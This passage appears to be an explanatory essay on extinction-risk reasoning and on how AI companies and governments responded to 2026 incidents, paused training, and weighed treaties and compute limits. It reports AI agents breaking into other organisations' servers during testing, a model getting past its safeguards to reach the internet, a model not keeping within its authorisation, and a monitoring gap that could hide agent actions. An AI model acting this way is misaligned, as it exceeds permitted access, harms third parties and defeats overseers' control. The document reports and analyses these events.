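Nobody can be sure whether Compton ever set such a limit. If he did, he is a rare example of a builder who named the risk at which he would stop. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton did not think competition with Hitler could justify a greater risk. Buck quoted him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

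The competition was also less close than it looked. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says that Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to continue because German scientists might be building their own bomb. Germany had mostly given up by 1942, largely for practical reasons, according to Inside Science. It surrendered two months before the first explosion of an atomic bomb, the Trinity test of July 16, 1945, but the scientists went ahead with the test anyway. Once thousands of people have spent years on a project, they can carry on even when the reason for starting it is gone.

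On the day of the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe said the idea never crossed his mind as he watched, and he worried only that the bomb might not go off. But according to Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (2025), Emilio Segrè, another of the physicists, remembered thinking for a moment that the air might be catching fire.

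### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Bethe was right that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere. Less than nine years after that test, scientists from the same laboratory badly underestimated Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that exploded with nearly twice the highest force they had predicted. They knew the stakes were high, and nuclear physics is as exact a science as any. Before either explosion, an outsider would have had trouble telling whether to trust the calculation.

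Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for this. A report that gives the chance of a disaster really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The real risk is the reported risk, multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

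For Trinity, the first part of the sum is zero, because Bethe said that ignition was impossible. But if there was one chance in 1,000 that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and one chance in 100 that the atmosphere would ignite if they had, the total risk was one in 100,000. That is more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. These inputs are invented, but they show that a proof of safety that looked flawless was not enough to bring the risk below that limit unless it was also very unlikely to be mistaken.

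Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the earth at 20 to 40 million years without knowing about radioactivity. The model may leave out something that matters, as when Castle Bravo's designers left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, as when a spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric ones. If a report on the nitrogen-fixing microbe had a 99% chance of using an adequate theory, a 95% chance of applying it with an adequate model, and a 99% chance of calculating correctly, the chance of all three would be about 93%.

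Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, where an error can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong.

Their main example is a safety report for a particle collider in New York. The report used an argument of around 30 steps to put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of failing, over a million times the risk it reported. The argument was in fact flawed, because it took the earth's long survival as evidence of safety, when observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets were. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark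 and Bostrom noticed this and repaired the argument. The corrected figure was lower than the original.

Ord and colleagues answer the objection that, by this logic, nobody could ever prove anything safe, not even dropping a pencil. They say that no one can think of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so disaster is just as likely to follow from *not* dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also say that independent arguments for safety help a great deal. If two such arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Konopinski's calculation helped less than a fully independent argument would have, because he and Bethe relied on the same physics.

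*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to courts, where a judge may have to decide whether an experiment should go ahead. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10^−40 for collider disasters. No human argument is nearly that reliable, so a judge given such a number should ask how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong.

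The formula matters less for AGI today than it will if the companies' arguments improve. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for mistakes makes little difference when the estimate is already high. It might turn 10% into 10.001%. AI companies have no calculation like Bethe's that puts the risk of losing control near zero. If one of them publishes a proof that its system, or a microbe the system has designed, has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the figure will mainly show how reliable the proof would have to be.

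### How far to trust the insiders

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a judgement, and it is hard to check. People can test a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days when she gives a 10% chance of rain, but nobody can do this for extinction. If you now think the risk is equally likely to be 10%, as Hubinger says, or zero, and humanity survives the decade, you should still give a 47% chance that he was right.

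Other experts disagree with him and with each other. Tegmark told CBS News that the chance of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%" if companies race without restraint. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, said that today's systems are nowhere near general human ability. These statements are hard to compare because Hubinger gave a chance of everybody dying within ten years, while Tegmark gave a chance of losing control within a few decades, under a condition that governments could change.

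Insiders know things that outsiders do not, such as how unreleased models behave, but they also have incentives that could bias their answers. Employees with shares in an AI company may prefer to believe that the danger is small. Yet a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely than others to take jobs in AI safety. These effects may not cancel out. Agreement among colleagues is weak evidence because they read the same papers and talk to one another every day.

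Ord and colleagues suggest that a theory which predicts rare disasters should also predict how often lesser ones happen. People can count the lesser ones, which partly tests the theory. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 give some support to researchers who expected AI agents to go beyond their instructions, although ABC News notes that people had switched off some of the safeguards. A run of small incidents shows that systems misbehave, but it is much weaker evidence that one of them could kill everyone.

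The estimates are still useful because some conclusions hold even if the estimates are far off. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times the limit attributed to Compton. Someone who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that Hubinger is right, and no danger otherwise, should still put the risk at 1%, which is more than 3,000 times that limit. At either level of risk, anyone who thinks Compton's limit was reasonable would stop building AGI.

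Under Jones's standard, deciding whether to go ahead requires a more precise risk estimate than anyone has. In his example, people should go ahead if the risk is about 1% a year, or 10% over a decade, but should never start if it is above about 1.7% a year, or about 15% over a decade. An estimate of "more than 10%" could fall on either side of that threshold.

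## Whether developers and governments have stopped when warned

The danger has not led any leading AI company to give up trying to build AGI, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their work after their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. If competition drives developers towards their own destruction, we would expect them to carry on when warned, or to pause too briefly to make much difference. The events of 2026 are the best test of this so far, because the warnings came from the behaviour of the companies' own systems and pausing cost the companies money.

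### Break-ins and pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI called the break-in a "significant security incident", according to ABC News. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

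OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face break-in it stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results.) OpenAI used that time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and expand its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to see how the models behaved.

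OpenAI paused in August both because of the break-in and because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its own safety rules. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and said the largest run had restarted on August 28. Six days after the restart, it began releasing Astra to selected customers, in a version that refused advanced hacking requests.

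Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On September 20, an OpenAI research model got past its safeguards and gained limited access to the internet, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted at most 11 days.

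Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is better evidence of restraint than the pauses in training, because OpenAI held back a product it had expected to sell within weeks, on the basis of test results alone.

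The grounds for resuming work were weaker. OpenAI chose the tests that its repairs had to pass, ran them and judged the results. On October 22, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported that a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had been training again for three weeks. The Hugging Face break-in was one of many cases. As a result of a wider review of its agents' activity, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions.

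### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race model described earlier suggests that a company has the strongest reason to cut its precautions when a rival is close behind, so the exception weakened the commitment when it was most needed.

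Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that it had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the start moved by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. He writes that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

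The company has also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to help make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

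People outside Anthropic cannot easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. The delay was probably real, because the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, before it sold shares to the public, already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and Tech Trenches grants that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the prospectus doesn't show that the delay came at an inconvenient time.

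The six-week delay may also have achieved very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic continued its other research, and if its researchers find better methods while they wait, the later run will produce a better model and recover much of the lost time. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues, but says it will make up for only part of the delay.

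Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right. A company three months ahead of its rival would lose half its lead by waiting six weeks, but the delay would do little for everyone else's safety if the company's research continued and its rivals did not wait.

Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are median estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty, and nobody has tested the model on a real slowdown.

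Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and two more models on November 9, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company can release a finished model and still train the next one more slowly, and Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But releases bring in money for later training and show rivals how far behind they are.

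### What the calls for restraint achieved

The Statement on Superintelligence was the clearest call for a halt. The Future of Life Institute published it in October 2025, before any of these incidents. It asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that people can do so safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio.

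In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress with a similar aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a new agency to oversee the technology. In late November, when the bill was still only a proposal, Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pass such measures.

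In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but it does not ask for a pause. One signatory added that the idea "works only if it is done internationally".

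A month later there was still no formal agreement to slow down, as Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. The White House did plan to vet the most advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them.

On September 12, Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators working inside them the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

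The proposal about evaluators is the only one Anthropic could act on alone, and Amodei says the company has begun working with them. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies do not seem to be giving evaluators all the access employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. That reason is understandable, but the limits on access would matter a great deal if they kept evaluators from seeing the work that most needed checking.

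After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a dialogue on superintelligence. The channel may help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not oblige either of them to slow down. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

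On November 22, after Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, also warned that progress in nearly every field could become too fast for humans to "understand or monitor", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and urged the industry to leave its "default path". The next day he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months to put safety first, and had called on every laboratory to spend most of its computing power on serving customers rather than on AI that improves AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with much of the warning but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so.

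On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, calling in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They also say the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

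They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and improving that probability to 1/4 lowers its perplexity to 4. Companies can measure this precisely, which would help them agree on a threshold. But perplexity doesn't measure danger, because later training can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks, including harmful ones, without making it any better at predicting text. OpenAI would also use other tests, and the limits would have to depend heavily on those.

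Amodei's November essay focuses on legislation. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help improve its successors, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He also wants the government to be able to block training or release if a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also fears that the largest companies would write the rules to keep out competitors.

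### How a binding halt would work

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government refused and raced ahead, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

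MIRI's researchers drafted a treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 operations and monitor runs above 10^22. People could keep using existing AI systems. The ban would last until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

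A limit on operations is easier to enforce than a limit on intelligence because it translates into a limit on how many chips run and for how long. Suppose a leading chip of 2023 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A forbidden run would take about a month on 1,000 of these chips and about five years on 16. The draft therefore requires monitoring only for clusters more powerful than 16 such chips.

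Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Very few companies can make them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced ones, so governments could record each chip when it leaves the factory. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023:

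1. Each chip occasionally saves a small record of the model it is training.
2. The owner gives inspectors a full account of the training run, including the data and the program.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and collect their records.
4. They repeat short pieces of the training and check that the results match the records.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a data centre with 100,000 chips secretly used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the 1,000 about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). The owner would not know which chips the inspectors would choose.

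The main objection to a legal limit on computation is that it controls chips, while progress in AI also comes from ideas. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every eight months. After four years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that needed 64 times as much computation at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered equipment that small businesses and universities own.

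MIRI's draft treaty would also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. That would make the treaty last longer, but it would require governments to police what scientists study and publish, a milder form of the surveillance that troubles Bostrom's critics. A country might also have hidden chips before the registry began. An imperfect treaty can still be useful, because a secret project with 2,000 chips, few colleagues and no published research to draw on would probably progress much more slowly than an open one with a million chips.

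### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang proposed an alternative that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had not yet joined Meta. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no major power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it, or that the rival might lose control of. A threatened state could spy on the project, then disrupt the training with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a sudden bid for superintelligence. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

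The idea has an advantage over a treaty because it requires no trust and relies on governments' existing fear of one another. To make it more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, for example, that states explain in advance which actions would provoke which response, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

But a state can deter a rival's bid for superintelligence only if it can recognise one. A government can see a missile launch within minutes, while a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one. Suppose a rival makes a real bid in one month out of 100, and spies notice 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of other months. Only about 15% of their alarms would be correct. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a harmless project, but if it waited for certainty, it might be too late to stop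 a real bid.

Supporters can reply that a government could respond to a doubtful alarm with more spying or a small act of sabotage, and save bombing and other worse measures for stronger evidence. This makes war less likely, but it also gives a determined rival time to move its work somewhere safer. Sabotage would not erase what the rival's researchers had learned, so the government might have to repeat it every few months. As each side became used to attacks on its computers, one could easily mistake a limited attack for the beginning of a war.

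### Two readings of the record

An optimist can point out that developers did stop, so competition did not make all restraint impossible. OpenAI paused expensive training twice within two months and withheld a model that failed its tests. Anthropic delayed a training run before anything had gone wrong with it. Rivals who had feuded for years agreed in public that they were moving too fast, and the two most powerful governments started to discuss the danger. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, and its competitors then copy them. OpenAI, for example, promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators.

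A pessimist can answer that the pauses were short and voluntary, and that most followed a failure. The August pause of reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and the September pause was shorter. Both began after agents had gone where they were not supposed to. The companies themselves decided when to restart, and none gave up its place among the leaders. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

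The pessimistic reading fits the pauses better, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against it. Pausing after an accident is sensible if people can repair the damage, as they could after the break-ins, but it would not bring back an escaped microbe. Developers have seldom stopped before a first failure. However, nobody had faced these incidents before 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic took more burdensome precautions in the autumn than they had in the spring.

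A short pause doesn't show that a company takes the danger seriously, because one that mainly wants to look responsible would also be willing to pause briefly. A pause long enough to let a rival overtake would be much better evidence. If Anthropic's security is still inadequate in January and Google has released another model, Anthropic will have to either wait and fall behind or lower the standard it has set itself. It would help if the company published that standard before deciding whether it had met it.

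Another sign would be outside control, so that restraint no longer depended on the goodwill of the people being restrained. For example, a company might accept a recommendation against a training run from evaluators with real access. Congress might pass a waiting period, and an agency might use its power to extend it against a company's wishes. Or the United States and China might agree to let inspectors count both countries' chips.

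The pessimistic reading would gain support if companies changed their safety rules whenever a model was about to break them, or if pauses became shorter as systems became more dangerous. Anthropic loosened its rules when it revised its pledge in February, but that is only one case.

Developers have so far paused only over faults they expected to fix. No company has yet found a fault in a system worth billions of dollars that it believed it could not fix. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei has not explained how the company would find this out.
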